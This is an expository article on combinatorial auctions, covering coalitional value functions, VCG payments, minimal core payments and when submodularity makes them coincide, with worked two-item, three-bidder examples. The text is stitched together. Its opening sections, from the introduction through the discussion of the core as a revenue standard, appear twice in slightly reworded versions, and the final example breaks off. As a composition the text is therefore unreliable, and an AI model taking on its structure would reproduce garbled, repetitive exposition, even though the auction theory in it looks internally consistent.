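# Submodular coalitional values in combinatorial auctions, and when VCG payments equal minimal core payments

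## The auction, the value of a coalition, VCG payments and the core

A combinatorial auction sells several items at once and lets bidders bid on packages as well as single items. Package bids matter when an item's value to a bidder depends on what else the bidder gets. For example, a mobile carrier may want radio licences for two neighbouring regions but have little use for either alone. The same format also works for buying. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, mention school milk in Chile and bus routes in London.

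After bidding, the auctioneer usually chooses the allocation with the highest total value. How much each winner pays is more contentious, and much of the theory concerns two payment rules. Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments, named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, make honest bidding each bidder's best policy. Minimal core payments have the lowest total at which no group of bidders could offer the seller a better deal. The two rules give the same payments in some auctions, but VCG payments bring in much less in others. The payments are always equal when the coalitional value function is submodular, which means roughly that a bidder adds no more value to a large group of bidders than to a small one.

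### Package bids and the efficient allocation

One seller owns a finite set of items and gets no value from keeping them. Each bidder i has a value vᵢ(X) for every package X. The empty package is worth zero, and adding an item never lowers a package's value. Preferences are quasilinear, meaning that a bidder who receives X and pays p has the payoff vᵢ(X) − p. The standard theory also assumes that bidders have no budget limits, so each can pay up to its full value for a package, and that each bidder's value depends on its own estimate, not on what rivals know.

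An allocation gives each item to at most one bidder. It is efficient if no other allocation has a higher total value. Each bidder names an amount for every package it cares about. The auctioneer then picks the combination of bids with the largest sum, accepting at most one bid from each bidder and selling no item twice. If the bids are the true values, this combination is an efficient allocation. Finding it can be computationally hard when there are many items, but this does not affect which payments are right.

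A simple example has two items and three bidders. Bidder A values the pair at 10 and a single item at 0. Bidder B values either item at b, bidder C values either item at c, and neither gains anything from a second item. The best allocation therefore either gives A the pair, for a total value of 10, or gives B and C one item each, for a total value of b + c. If (b, c) = (4, 3), then b + c is 7 and A should win, but if (b, c) = (6, 6), then b + c is 12 and B and C should win.

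### The value of a coalition

Write N for the set of all bidders. For any group S of bidders, the coalitional value function w(S) is the largest total value obtainable by giving the seller's items to the bidders in S:

w(S) = the maximum, over all ways of dividing the items among the members of S, of the sum of vᵢ(Xᵢ) over i in S.

The value of the efficient allocation is w(N), and w(∅) = 0. Every group S here implicitly includes the seller. A group of bidders without the seller is worth zero, since it has nothing to trade. Many papers list the seller as player 0 and include it explicitly in the set, which changes only the notation.

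That zero depends on the seller owning everything at the start. Rostek and Yoder (2025), in *Reallocative Auctions and Core Selection*, study auctions in which bidders already own goods and may sell as well as buy. Unlike in an ordinary sale, bidders can then create value among themselves, and the VCG outcome can fall outside the core even with a single good on offer.

For the example, w takes these values:

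| Bidders who trade with the seller | w when (b, c) = (4, 3) | w when (b, c) = (6, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 6 |
| A and B | 10 | 10 |
| A and C | 10 | 10 |
| B and C | 7 | 12 |
| A, B and C | 10 | 12 |

In the row for A and B, the two bidders can do no better than to give A both items, because if B takes one, the other is useless to A.

Bidder i's marginal contribution is w(N) − w(N∖i), the amount by which the total value would fall if i stayed away, where N∖i means every bidder except i. With (4, 3), A's marginal contribution is 10 − 7 = 3, and B's and C's are both 0. With (6, 6), A's is 0, and B's and C's are each 12 − 10 = 2.

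### VCG payments

Under VCG the auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total value according to the bids and charges each bidder the value that the other bidders lose because this bidder takes part. If X* is the chosen allocation, bidder i pays

pᵢ = w(N∖i) − the sum of vⱼ(X*ⱼ) over all bidders j other than i.

The term w(N∖i) is what the others could achieve among themselves if i had never turned up. The sum after the minus sign is what they get with i present. A loser pays nothing, because the others achieve just as much with the loser there as without. For a winner, subtracting the payment from the value of the package leaves

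vᵢ(X*ᵢ) − pᵢ = w(N) − w(N∖i),

since vᵢ(X*ᵢ) and the others' values add up to w(N). A bidder's payoff under VCG is thus exactly its marginal contribution, and the seller keeps whatever remains of w(N).

With one item for sale, the VCG rule reduces to Vickrey's 1961 second-price auction. If the highest bid is 10 and the next is 8, the winner pays 8, the value the displaced bidder would have gotten from the item.

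In the example with (4, 3), A wins. Without A, the others would get a total value of 7 instead of 0, so A pays 7 and has a surplus of 3. With (6, 6), B and C win. Without B, the best allocation would give A the pair, for a value of 10. With B present, C gets 6 and A gets nothing, so B pays 10 − 6 = 4. By the same calculation, C pays 4. B and C each have a surplus of 2, and the seller collects 8.

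Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy under this rule, meaning that no other bid does better whatever the rivals bid. Ausubel and Milgrom give a short proof. For any given bids by the others, bidder i's payoff is its true value for the package it gets, plus the sum of the others' bids for the packages they get, minus w(N∖i), which is computed from the others' bids. Since i cannot change w(N∖i), it wants the auctioneer to choose the allocation that maximises its true value plus the others' bids. The auctioneer maximises i's bid plus the others' bids, so i can do no better than to bid its true value.

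When B and C have values (6, 6) and the others bid honestly, B wins with any bid above 4 and pays 4. If B bids below 4, A wins the pair and B loses its payoff of 2. When the values are (4, 3), B could win by bidding more than 7, because its bid and C's 3 would then total more than A's 10. But B would have to pay 10 − 3 = 7 for an item worth 4 to it.

This argument depends on the assumption that bidders have no budget limits, as an example in Ausubel and Milgrom shows. In the example, no bidder can spend more than $1.2 billion. One bidder values a single licence at $1 billion and a pair at $2 billion. A rival bids $0.8 billion for one licence, and a third bidder, who also wants one, will bid either $1.1 billion or nothing. The first bidder's VCG payment would be $0.8 billion in either case, well within its budget, but it cannot bid its true value for the pair. If the third bidder bids nothing,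 the first bidder does best by winning both licences. With a package bid of $1.2 billion, it can do so only by bidding less than $0.4 billion for a single licence, because with a higher single-licence bid the auctioneer would split the licences between it and the rival. If the third bidder bids $1.1 billion, the first bidder does best by winning one licence, which requires a single-licence bid above $0.8 billion. No bid is best in both cases, so the first bidder has no dominant strategy.

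Green and Laffont, and Holmström after them, proved in 1979 that under these assumptions VCG is the only rule that makes truthful bidding a dominant strategy, always allocates the items efficiently, and neither charges nor pays losers. The version in Ausubel and Milgrom requires the set of possible valuations to include the zero valuation and to be connected, meaning that a smooth path within the set joins any two valuations. If an efficient auction sets losers' payments to zero but charges winners differently from VCG, some bidder will sometimes gain by misreporting.

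### The core and minimal core payments

The core is a notion from cooperative game theory, the study of what groups can achieve by acting together. Take any division of the total value, with a payoff π₀ for the seller, which is simply the revenue, and a payoff πᵢ for each bidder. The division is in the core if it meets two conditions:

- the payoffs add up to the whole: π₀ plus the sum of πᵢ over all bidders equals w(N);
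- no coalition falls short of what it could earn by itself: for every group S of bidders, π₀ plus the sum of πᵢ over S is at least w(S), and no bidder's payoff is negative.

If the inequality fails for some S, the seller and the bidders in S could abandon the auction, trade among themselves and divide w(S) so that each of them is better off. They are then called a blocking coalition. Every core outcome is efficient because the payoffs must add up to w(N).

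The core is never empty here. Maniyar (2026) notes in *Fair Combinatorial Auctions* that its simplest member is the outcome where winners pay their full values, so the seller receives all of w(N) and every bidder ends with zero. No coalition can object, since the seller alone already has as much as any coalition could make. The more interesting core outcomes are those where bidders pay little.

To see how little, it helps to turn the conditions on payoffs into conditions on payments. Take a group T of bidders and look at the coalition of the seller and everyone outside T. The seller's payoff is the sum of all payments, and each bidder outside T has its value minus its own payment. When these payoffs are added up, the payments of the bidders outside T cancel. What remains is the payments of T plus the values that the others receive, and this must be at least w(N∖T). In other words,

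the total payment by T ≥ w(N∖T) − the sum of vⱼ(X*ⱼ) over all bidders j outside T.

The right-hand side has the same form as the VCG payment, with a group in place of a single bidder. Each group must pay, in total, at least the value that everyone else loses because the group takes part. *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* (2025) therefore calls core prices "group VCG prices". When T is a single bidder, the condition requires that bidder to pay at least its VCG payment, so core revenue is never below VCG revenue. The VCG payments are themselves in the core if no group is required to pay more than the sum of its members' VCG payments, and otherwise they are not.

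Minimal core payments are the core payments that give the seller the least total revenue. The set of these payments is also called the minimum-revenue core.

In the (4, 3) case, B and C win nothing and pay nothing. The seller, B and C could generate a value of 7 without A, so A must pay at least 7 in the core, and A will not pay more than 10, its value for the pair. The minimal core payment is therefore 7, the same as the VCG payment.

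Now (6, 6). Separately, B and C must pay at least 4 each, as under VCG. But with both of them gone the seller could sell the pair to A for 10, so the core also requires

p_B + p_C ≥ 10.

The VCG payments of 4 and 4 total 8 and fail this test. A and the seller form the blocking coalition because together they have 8 under VCG (the seller's revenue plus nothing for A) and would have 10 by trading alone. If A bought both items for 9, for example, the seller and A would each be better off by 1. Core revenue is therefore at least 10, and it is at most 12 because neither B nor C will pay more than 6. Minimal core payments total 10, with B paying anywhere from 4 to 6 and C the rest. Auction designers have proposed several ways of choosing the split.

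The gap of 2 between the rules arises because B and C each get a discount for the same joint win over A. B's VCG payment is low because C helps B outbid A, and C's is low because B helps C. This cannot happen with a single item, as there is only one winner. The winner's core payment lies between the second-highest value and its own, so the minimum is the second price. It also does not happen if the seller has k identical items and each bidder wants just one. *Core-competitive Auctions* (2015) records that core revenue then ranges from k times the (k + 1)th highest value to the sum of the k highest values. The lower end is again VCG revenue.

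### The core as the standard of competitive revenue

VCG payments fall short of the core in the (6, 6) case. Whether this is a defect depends on why the core should be a standard, and the threat of a side deal is only one reason to use it.

The simplest argument for core payments is about offers the seller has already received. Day and Milgrom (2007) point out in *Core-Selecting Package Auctions* that if payments are outside the core with respect to the bids, some group of bidders offered more in total than the winners are paying, and the auctioneer turned the offer down. In the example, A bid 10 for the pair, and the seller sells the items for 8. Day and Milgrom ask the reader to imagine explaining this to the seller, or to a sceptical public if the seller is a government. This would be embarrassing even if nobody could trade outside the auction, which seems to me the argument's main strength.

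## The auction, the value of a coalition, VCG payments and the core

A combinatorial auction sells several items at once and lets bidders bid on packages as well as single items. Package bids matter when an item's value to a bidder depends on what else the bidder gets. For example, a mobile carrier may want radio licences for two neighbouring regions but have little use for either alone. The format also works for buying. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, mention its use for school milk in Chile and bus routes in London.

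Once the bids are in, the auctioneer usually chooses the allocation with the highest total value. How much each winner should pay is more contentious, and much of the theory concerns two payment rules. Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments, named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, make it best for each bidder to bid honestly. Minimal core payments have the lowest total at which no group of bidders could offer the seller a better deal. In some auctions the two rules give the same payments, and in others VCG raises much less revenue. They always agree when the coalitional value function is submodular, which means roughly that a bidder adds no more value to a large group of bidders than to a small one.

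### Package bids and the efficient allocation

One seller owns a finite set of items and gets nothing from keeping them. Each bidder i has a value vᵢ(X) for every package X. The empty package is worth zero, and adding an item never makes a package worth less. A bidder who receives X and pays p has the payoff vᵢ(X) − p, so preferences are quasilinear. Under the standard assumptions, bidders also have no budget limits, so each can pay as much as a package is worth to it. Each bidder's value depends on its own estimate and not on what rivals know.

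An allocation gives each item to at most one bidder. It is efficient if no other allocation has a higher total value. Each bidder names an amount for every package it cares about, and the auctioneer picks the combination of bids with the largest sum, accepting at most one bid from each bidder and selling no item twice. If the bids are the true values, this combination is efficient. Finding it can be computationally hard when there are many items, but this does not affect which payments are right.

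Suppose an auction has two items and three bidders. Bidder A wants only the pair, which is worth 10 to it. Either item is worth b to bidder B and c to bidder C, and a second item adds nothing for them. The best allocation either gives A the pair, for a value of 10, or gives B and C one item each, for a total value of b + c. If b = 4 and c = 3, that total is 7, so A should win. If b = c = 6, it is 12, so B and C should win.

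### The value of a coalition

Write N for the set of all bidders. For any group S of bidders, the coalitional value function w(S) is the largest total value obtainable by giving the seller's items to the bidders in S:

w(S) = the maximum, over all ways of dividing the items among the members of S, of the sum of vᵢ(Xᵢ) over i in S.

The efficient allocation has value w(N), and w(∅) = 0. The seller counts as a member of every group S. A group of bidders without the seller is worth zero, since it has nothing to trade. Many papers include the seller in the set explicitly as player 0, which changes only the notation.

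A coalition without the seller has zero value only because the seller owns everything at the start. Rostek and Yoder (2025), in *Reallocative Auctions and Core Selection*, study auctions in which bidders start with goods of their own and may sell as well as buy. Bidders can then create value among themselves, and the VCG outcome can fall outside the core even with a single good on offer.

For the example, w takes these values:

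| Bidders who trade with the seller | w when (b, c) = (4, 3) | w when (b, c) = (6, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 6 |
| A and B | 10 | 10 |
| A and C | 10 | 10 |
| B and C | 7 | 12 |
| A, B and C | 10 | 12 |

In the row for A and B, the two can do no better than to give A both items, because if B takes one, the other is useless to A.

Bidder i's marginal contribution is how much the total value would fall if i stayed away, w(N) − w(N∖i), where N∖i is the set of all bidders except i. With (4, 3), A's marginal contribution is 10 − 7 = 3, and B's and C's are 0. With (6, 6), A's is 0, and B's and C's are 12 − 10 = 2 each.

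### VCG payments

Under VCG the auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total value according to the bids and charges each bidder the value that the other bidders lose because this bidder takes part. If X* is the chosen allocation, bidder i pays

pᵢ = w(N∖i) − the sum of vⱼ(X*ⱼ) over all bidders j other than i.

The term w(N∖i) is what the others could achieve among themselves if i had never turned up. The sum after the minus sign is what they get with i present. A loser pays nothing, because the others achieve just as much with the loser there as without. For a winner, subtracting the payment from the value of the package leaves

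vᵢ(X*ᵢ) − pᵢ = w(N) − w(N∖i),

since vᵢ(X*ᵢ) and the others' values add up to w(N). A bidder's payoff under VCG is thus exactly its marginal contribution, and the seller keeps whatever remains of w(N).

With one item for sale, the VCG rule reduces to Vickrey's (1961) second-price auction. If the highest bid is 10 and the next is 8, the winner displaces a bidder who values the item at 8, and so pays 8.

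In the example with (4, 3), A wins. The others would have had a total value of 7 without A, and they get nothing when A takes part, so A pays 7 and keeps 3. With (6, 6), B and C win. Without B, the other two could have had a total value of at most 10, by giving A the pair. When B takes part, their total is C's 6. So B pays 10 − 6 = 4, and C pays 4 by the same calculation. Each keeps 2, and the seller collects 8.

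Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy under this rule, meaning that no other bid does better, whatever the rivals bid. Ausubel and Milgrom give a short proof. For any fixed bids by the others, honest or not, bidder i's payoff is its true value for the package it gets, plus the sum of the others' bids for the packages they get, minus w(N∖i). The auctioneer computes w(N∖i) from the others' bids alone, so i cannot change it. Bidder i therefore wants the allocation that maximises its true value plus the others' bids. The auctioneer chooses the allocation that maximises i's bid plus the others' bids, so i gets the allocation it wants by bidding its true value.

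When B and C have values (6, 6) and everyone but B bids honestly, B wins with any bid above 4 and always pays 4. If B bids below 4, A wins the pair and B loses its payoff of 2. With values (4, 3), B could win by bidding more than 7, because its bid and C's 3 would then total more than A's 10. But B would have to pay 10 − 3 = 7 for an item worth 4.

This argument depends on bidders having no budget limits, as an example in Ausubel and Milgrom shows. Suppose no bidder can spend more than $1.2 billion. One bidder values a single licence at $1 billion and a pair at $2 billion. A rival bids $0.8 billion for one licence, and a third bidder, who also wants one, will bid either $1.1 billion or nothing. The first bidder's VCG payment would be $0.8 billion in either case, well within its budget, but it cannot bid its true value for the pair. If the third bidder bids nothing, the first bidder does best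 to win both licences. Its package bid is capped at $1.2 billion, so it must bid less than $0.4 billion for a single licence, or the auctioneer would split the licences between it and the rival. If the third bidder bids $1.1 billion, the first bidder does best to win one licence, which requires a single-licence bid above $0.8 billion. No bid is best in both cases, so the first bidder has no dominant strategy.

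Green and Laffont, and Holmström, proved in 1979 that under weak conditions VCG is the only rule for which truthful bidding is a dominant strategy, the allocation is always efficient, and losers neither pay nor receive anything. The version in Ausubel and Milgrom requires the set of possible valuations to include the zero valuation and to be connected, in the sense that a smooth path within the set joins any two valuations. Under these conditions, if an auction is always efficient and losers neither pay nor receive anything, but its payments differ from VCG's, some bidder will sometimes gain by misreporting.

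### The core and minimal core payments

The core is a notion from cooperative game theory, the study of what groups can achieve by acting together. Take any division of the total value, with a payoff π₀ for the seller, which is simply the revenue, and a payoff πᵢ for each bidder. The division is in the core if it meets two conditions:

- the payoffs add up to the whole: π₀ plus the sum of πᵢ over all bidders equals w(N);
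- no coalition falls short of what it could earn by itself: for every group S of bidders, π₀ plus the sum of πᵢ over S is at least w(S), and no bidder's payoff is negative.

If the inequality fails for some S, the seller and the bidders in S could trade among themselves and divide w(S) so that each of them is better off than under the proposed division. They are then a blocking coalition. Every core outcome is efficient because the payoffs must add up to w(N).

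The core is never empty here. Maniyar (2026) notes in *Fair Combinatorial Auctions* that in its simplest member, winners pay their full values, so the seller receives all of w(N) and every bidder ends with zero. No coalition can improve on that, since the seller already has as much as any coalition could make. The interesting core outcomes are those where bidders pay little.

To see how little, it helps to turn the conditions on payoffs into conditions on payments. Take a group T of bidders and look at the coalition of the seller and everyone outside T. The seller's payoff is the sum of all payments, and each bidder outside T has its value minus its own payment. When these payoffs are added up, the payments of the bidders outside T cancel. What remains is the payments of T plus the values that the others receive, and this must be at least w(N∖T). In other words,

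the total payment by T ≥ w(N∖T) − the sum of vⱼ(X*ⱼ) over all bidders j outside T.

The right-hand side is the VCG payment formula with a group in place of a single bidder. Each group must pay, in total, at least the value that everyone else loses because the group takes part. *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* (2025) accordingly describes core prices as "group VCG prices". If T is a single bidder, the condition is that the bidder pays at least its VCG payment. So no bidder pays less in the core than under VCG, and core revenue is never below VCG revenue. The VCG payments lie in the core if and only if no group's required total exceeds the sum of its members' VCG payments.

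Minimal core payments are the core payments that give the seller the least total revenue. The set of them is also called the minimum-revenue core.

In the first case, (4, 3), B and C win nothing and pay nothing. The seller, B and C could make 7 without A, and the pair is worth 10 to A, so A's core payment can be anything from 7 to 10. The minimal core payment is 7, the same as the VCG payment.

When B and C each value their item at 6, each must pay at least 4, as under VCG. Their payments must also total at least 10, because the seller could otherwise sell the pair to A for 10. The VCG payments total only 8, so A and the seller form a blocking coalition. Together they get 8 under VCG, all of it the seller's revenue, but would get 10 by trading alone. For example, if A bought both items for 9, A and the seller would each be better off by 1. Since neither B nor C will pay more than 6, core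 revenue ranges from 10 to 12. Minimal core payments total exactly 10, with B paying between 4 and 6 and C paying the rest. Auction designers have proposed several ways of choosing the split.

The gap of 2 between the rules arises because B's VCG payment is low when C helps outbid A, and C's is low when B does. This cannot happen with a single item, as there is only one winner. The winner's core payment then lies between the second-highest value and its own value, and the lower end is the VCG payment. There is also no gap if the seller has k identical items and each bidder wants just one. According to *Core-competitive Auctions* (2015), core revenue then ranges from k times the (k + 1)th highest value to the sum of the k highest values, and the lower end is again VCG revenue.

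### The core as the standard of competitive revenue

We can check by arithmetic that VCG payments fall short of the core in the (6, 6) case, but whether this is a defect depends on why we should use the core as a standard.

The simplest reason to want payments in the core is that the seller otherwise turns down a higher offer. Day and Milgrom (2007) point out in *Core-Selecting Package Auctions* that if payments are outside the core with respect to the bids, some group of bidders offered more in total than the winners are paying. In the example, A bid 10 for the pair, and the seller sells the items for 8. Day and Milgrom ask the reader to imagine explaining this to the seller, or to a sceptical public if the seller is a government. The argument does not require that anyone be able to make a deal outside the auction, so it applies even to a government agency, which usually cannot.

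In *Ascending Proxy Auctions*, Ausubel and Milgrom give a more theoretical justification, in which many brokers compete to hire the participants in the auction. A broker pays the seller a price for the items and pays each bidder it hires a wage, and keeps the value that group creates. Ausubel and Milgrom compare the bidders to workers and the seller to a supplier of capital. Competition is in equilibrium when the broker who does the hiring breaks even and no other broker could profit by hiring a different group. The first condition means that the wages and the price add up to w(N). The second means that, for every S, the wages of S and the price add up to at least w(S). These are the two conditions for the core, so core payoffs and competitive prices are the same.

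The VCG payoffs for (6, 6) fail as competitive prices in this way. Under these payoffs, the items are priced at 8, B and C each earn a wage of 2, and A's wage is 0. A broker could hire A for 0.5, buy the items for 9, create a value of 10 and keep 0.5. Other brokers would bid the price of the items up to 10, where that profit disappears.

The US Federal Communications Commission's (FCC's) incentive auction of 2016–17 gives an example of a blocking coalition. Its assignment stage decided which specific frequency blocks each winner received, at VCG payments. Maniyar reports that, around DeKalb, Illinois, and Kenosha, Wisconsin, T-Mobile and U.S. Cellular bid a total of $12.2 million for the blocks they won, and neither paid anything. Dish Network had bid about $237,000 for one of the blocks that U.S. Cellular got free, so the seller and Dish could both have gained from a sale of that block at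 any price between zero and Dish's bid. For a later spectrum sale, the FCC's *Auction 110 Assignment Phase Technical Guide* (2021) requires payments to be in the core, which means they must be high enough that no bidder or group of bidders would pay more for another feasible assignment. Among such payments, the FCC chooses those with the smallest total.

Competitive revenue can still be low, however. Maniyar gives the case of three identical licences and two buyers who want one each, at values of 10 and 8. VCG payments are zero, and they are in the core because there are more licences than buyers, so no losing buyer could offer the seller more. Maniyar thinks a division can be stable and still unfair to the seller, and argues for a more equal point in the core, where the seller and both buyers get 6 each. Minimal core payments are only the least the winners can pay without another group being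 able to make a better offer, so they don't settle how the gains should be shared.

The auctioneer can check whether payments are in the core only against the bids, which may differ from bidders' true values. This is harmless under VCG, because no bidder can gain by misreporting. Where minimal core payments exceed VCG payments, bidders may gain by understating their values, and payments in the core of the reported values may then lie outside the core of the true ones.

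## What submodularity of the coalitional value function says

In the (6, 6) case, bidder B adds nothing to the total value when A is the only other bidder, but adds 2 when C is there too. Submodularity rules out this pattern, in which a bidder becomes more valuable as others join. The coalitional value function w is submodular if, for any group of bidders S, any larger group T that includes all of S, and any bidder i outside T,

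w(S ∪ i) − w(S) ≥ w(T ∪ i) − w(T),

where S ∪ i means S together with i. The left side is what i adds to the smaller group, and the right side is what i adds to the larger one. This contribution may stay the same as the group grows, but it may never rise. As before, the seller belongs to both groups.

The values of w in the running example give each bidder's contribution to every group it could join. Letters in brackets show which bidder is already in the group.

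| Values (b, c) | Bidder who joins | Joins nobody | Joins one other bidder | Joins both others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | A | 10 | 6 (B), 7 (C) | 3 |
| (4, 3) | B | 4 | 0 (A), 4 (C) | 0 |
| (4, 3) | C | 3 | 0 (A), 3 (B) | 0 |
| (6, 6) | A | 10 | 4 (B), 4 (C) | 0 |
| (6, 6) | B | 6 | 0 (A), 6 (C) | 2 |
| (6, 6) | C | 6 | 0 (A), 6 (B) | 2 |

With (4, 3), no bidder's contribution rises as the group grows, so w is submodular. With (6, 6), A's contribution falls as the group grows, but B's rises from 0 to 2 when C joins A, because B can outbid A only with C's help. C's contribution rises in the same way when B joins A, so w is not submodular.

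### Equivalent inequalities

Milgrom (2011), in *Substitute Goods and Multi-Item Auctions*, gives two other inequalities that define the same property. One applies to any two groups S and T:

w(S) + w(T) ≥ w(S ∪ T) + w(S ∩ T),

where S ∪ T contains everyone in either group and S ∩ T contains those in both. The other applies to any group S and any two bidders i and j outside it:

w(S ∪ i) + w(S ∪ j) ≥ w(S ∪ i ∪ j) + w(S).

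Subtracting w(S) and w(S ∪ j) from both sides of this pair inequality shows that i adds at least as much to S as to S ∪ j.

The three forms are equivalent. The pair inequality means that i's contribution cannot rise when one more bidder joins the group. If S is contained in T, adding bidders to S one at a time produces T, so i adds no more to T than to S, which is the definition of submodularity. To derive the inequality on unions and intersections from the definition, let S and T be any two groups. Adding the bidders who are in S but not in T one by one to S ∩ T gives S, and adding them to T gives S ∪ T. Each bidder adds at least as much in the first case, because the group they join is contained in the one they join in the second, so w(S) − w(S ∩ T) ≥ w(S ∪ T) − w(T). Applying this inequality to S ∪ i and S ∪ j, whose intersection is S, gives the pair inequality.

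The inequality on unions and intersections is convenient in proofs. *Auction-based allocation of routes in capacity-constrained networks* (2026) uses it for a model in which bidders compete for capacity on a network. The proof starts with the best node prices for each of two groups of bidders. Taking the higher of the two prices at every node gives an upper limit on the value of the union, and taking the lower gives one for the intersection. Robles and Núñez (2014), in *One-seller assignment markets with multi-unit demands*, study buyers who each want up to a fixed number of items and value a package at the sum of its items' values. If every buyer wants one item, the pair inequality follows from a theorem that Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Robles and Núñez extend this result by replacing a buyer who wants r items with r copies who want one each. Adding the buyer to a group then means adding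 all r copies, and the inequality on unions and intersections applies to them all at once.

The pair inequality is the easiest to check in a particular auction. There is one inequality for each pair of bidders and each group of the remaining bidders, so an auction with three bidders has 6 and an auction with ten has 11,520.

When no other bidders are present, the pair inequality reduces to w({i}) + w({j}) ≥ w({i, j}), which always holds. In the best allocation for i and j, the package that i gets is worth at most w({i}), because i could have had the same package alone, and the same is true of j. With only two bidders there is no other inequality to check, so w is always submodular, even if the items are worth far more together than apart.

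With three bidders, therefore, only the inequalities with the third bidder present can fail. In the example, if neither b nor c is above 10, the only one that can fail is the one for B and C with A present:

10 + 10 ≥ max(10, b + c) + 10.

This holds exactly when b + c is at most 10, which is A's value for the pair, and w is then submodular. When b and c are both 6, the left side is 20 and the right side is 22. The shortfall of 2 equals the gap between VCG revenue and minimal core revenue.

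Submodularity can fail even if the third bidder's needs are less extreme than A's. Mishra and Parkes (2004), in *Ascending Price Vickrey Auctions For General Valuations*, give an example with two items and three buyers. Buyer 1 wants only item 1, at a value of 3, and buyer 2 wants only item 2, at a value of 6. Buyer 3 values item 1 at 0, item 2 at 2 and the pair at 4. Buyer 1 adds 1 to the total value when only buyer 3 is present (from 4 to 5), but adds 3 when buyer 2 is also present (from 6 to 9).

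### What new entrants do to VCG payoffs

The function w is submodular if and only if, for every possible set of participants, no bidder's VCG payoff rises when another bidder enters. Milgrom calls this theorem "Vickrey Monotonicity". If the participants are bidder i and a group S, i's VCG payoff is its marginal contribution, w(S ∪ i) − w(S). If bidder j then enters, i's payoff becomes w(S ∪ i ∪ j) − w(S ∪ j). The pair inequality for S, i and j holds exactly when the new payoff is no higher than the old one.

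With (4, 3), if A is the only bidder, it pays nothing and keeps 10. When B enters, A pays 4 and keeps 6, and when C enters as well, A pays 7 and keeps 3. With (6, 6), if A and C are the only bidders, A wins the pair, pays 6 and keeps 4, and C gets nothing. When B enters, A's payoff falls from 4 to 0, but C's rises from 0 to 2, even though B wants the same items as C. In a single-item auction, a new bidder can never help an existing one.

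The theorem covers every possible order of entry, and a new bidder can lower the others' payoffs even when w is not submodular. If B and C are the only bidders in the (6, 6) case, each gets an item free, for a payoff of 6. When A enters, each pays 4 and has a payoff of 2.

### Submodularity of a bidder's own values

A single bidder's value function v can also be submodular, which means that an item adds no more value to a package than to any smaller package contained in it. This property concerns sets of items, while submodularity of w concerns sets of bidders, and neither implies the other.

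A's values in the running example are not submodular, since the first item adds 0 and the second adds 10. Yet w is submodular when (b, c) = (4, 3). Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, acknowledge that such cases exist but say the observation can mislead. An auction designer may know what kinds of values each bidder could have, but usually does not know which combination will occur. If B's value were 8 instead of 4, b + c would be 11 and w would no longer be submodular.

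For the reverse case, consider an auction with three items, x, y and z, and four bidders:

- E values x at 2, y at 2 and z at 4, and any package at the sum of its items' values, up to a maximum of 4;
- F wants only z, G wants only x and H wants only y, each at a value of 2.

All four bidders have submodular values. If only E and F take part, the best allocation gives E both x and y and gives F item z, for a total of 6. Adding either G or H alone leaves the total at 6. But if both join, G can take x, H can take y and E can switch to z, for a total of 8. So w is not submodular, because G adds 0 to the group of E and F but 2 to the group of E, F and H.

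The distinction matters when reading the early literature. *Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding* (Ausubel and Milgrom, 2001) defines goods as substitutes if a package adds less value to larger packages, and states that w is submodular if goods are substitutes for every bidder. The example with E contradicts the theorem under that definition. But the proof uses a stronger condition, that raising the price of one item never lowers the demand for another. E does not satisfy it, because a higher price for x can lead E to drop both x and y and buy z instead. Ausubel and Milgrom's later paper defines substitutes by this price condition.

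### Convexity of the game that includes the seller

In cooperative game theory, a game is convex if every player adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to any smaller coalition contained in it. This inequality reverses the one for submodularity, and it applies to all players, including the seller, and to coalitions without the seller.

The whole game, including the seller, is not submodular even when w is submodular over bidders. The bidders in S create no value without the seller, so the seller adds w(S), which never falls as S grows. Likewise, a bidder adds nothing to a group without the seller but may add a lot once the seller is there.

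The whole game is usually not convex either, because bidders compete for the same items. With (4, 3), A adds 10 by joining the seller alone but only 6 by joining the seller and B. Maniyar gives a case in which the seller creates a value of 80 with one buyer and 40 with another, but only 100 with both. A 1989 theorem by Dutta and Ray, which finds the most equal division in the core of any convex game, therefore does not apply directly to auctions.

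Robles and Núñez prove that in their markets the game is convex only if w(S) is the sum of w({i}) over the buyers i in S, where w({i}) is the value the seller could create with buyer i alone. Convexity implies that w(S) is at least this sum, and submodularity implies that it is at most this sum. The same reasoning applies to any auction in which w is submodular, so if the game is also convex, the bidders do not compete. Each bidder's VCG payoff is then w({i}), these payoffs add up to w(N), and the seller gets nothing. An example is Maniyar's auction of three licences to two buyers who want one each.

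### The buyers-are-substitutes condition

The buyers-are-substitutes condition is similar to submodularity, but it considers only removals from the full set of bidders N. For every group T of bidders,

w(N) − w(N∖T) ≥ the sum of w(N) − w(N∖i) over all bidders i in T.

This means that losing a group lowers the total value by at least the sum of the reductions from losing each member separately. With (4, 3), losing A and B together lowers it by 7, while losing A alone lowers it by 3 and losing B alone by 0. With (6, 6), the condition fails. Losing B or C alone lowers the total value by 2, for a sum of 4, but losing both also lowers it by only 2, because A then wins the pair. As Maniyar reports, Bikhchandani and Ostroy proved that the condition holds exactly when VCG payments are in the core.

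The similar names for these conditions can be confusing. Ausubel and Milgrom (2001) use "buyers are mutual substitutes" for submodularity of w and give the weaker condition only in a footnote. Mishra and Parkes define "buyers are substitutes" by the weaker condition, as most later papers do, but their intuitive explanation, that buyers add less as the economy grows, fits submodularity better.

Submodularity implies the buyers-are-substitutes condition. If the members of T leave N one by one, each departure lowers the coalitional value by at least as much as if that member alone had left N, because the remaining group is smaller. Adding up these losses gives the condition. The same argument works for any group S in place of N, and Robles and Núñez list the resulting inequality for every S as another equivalent form of submodularity. The buyers-are-substitutes condition requires it only for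 N.

Adding a bidder D to the (6, 6) case shows that the buyers-are-substitutes condition is strictly weaker. D values the pair at 20 and a single item at 0. D wins both items, so w(N) = 20. Without D, the best allocation gives B and C one item each, for a total of 12. D's marginal contribution is 8, and its VCG payment is 12. The marginal contributions of A, B and C are 0, because D wins whether or not any one of them takes part.

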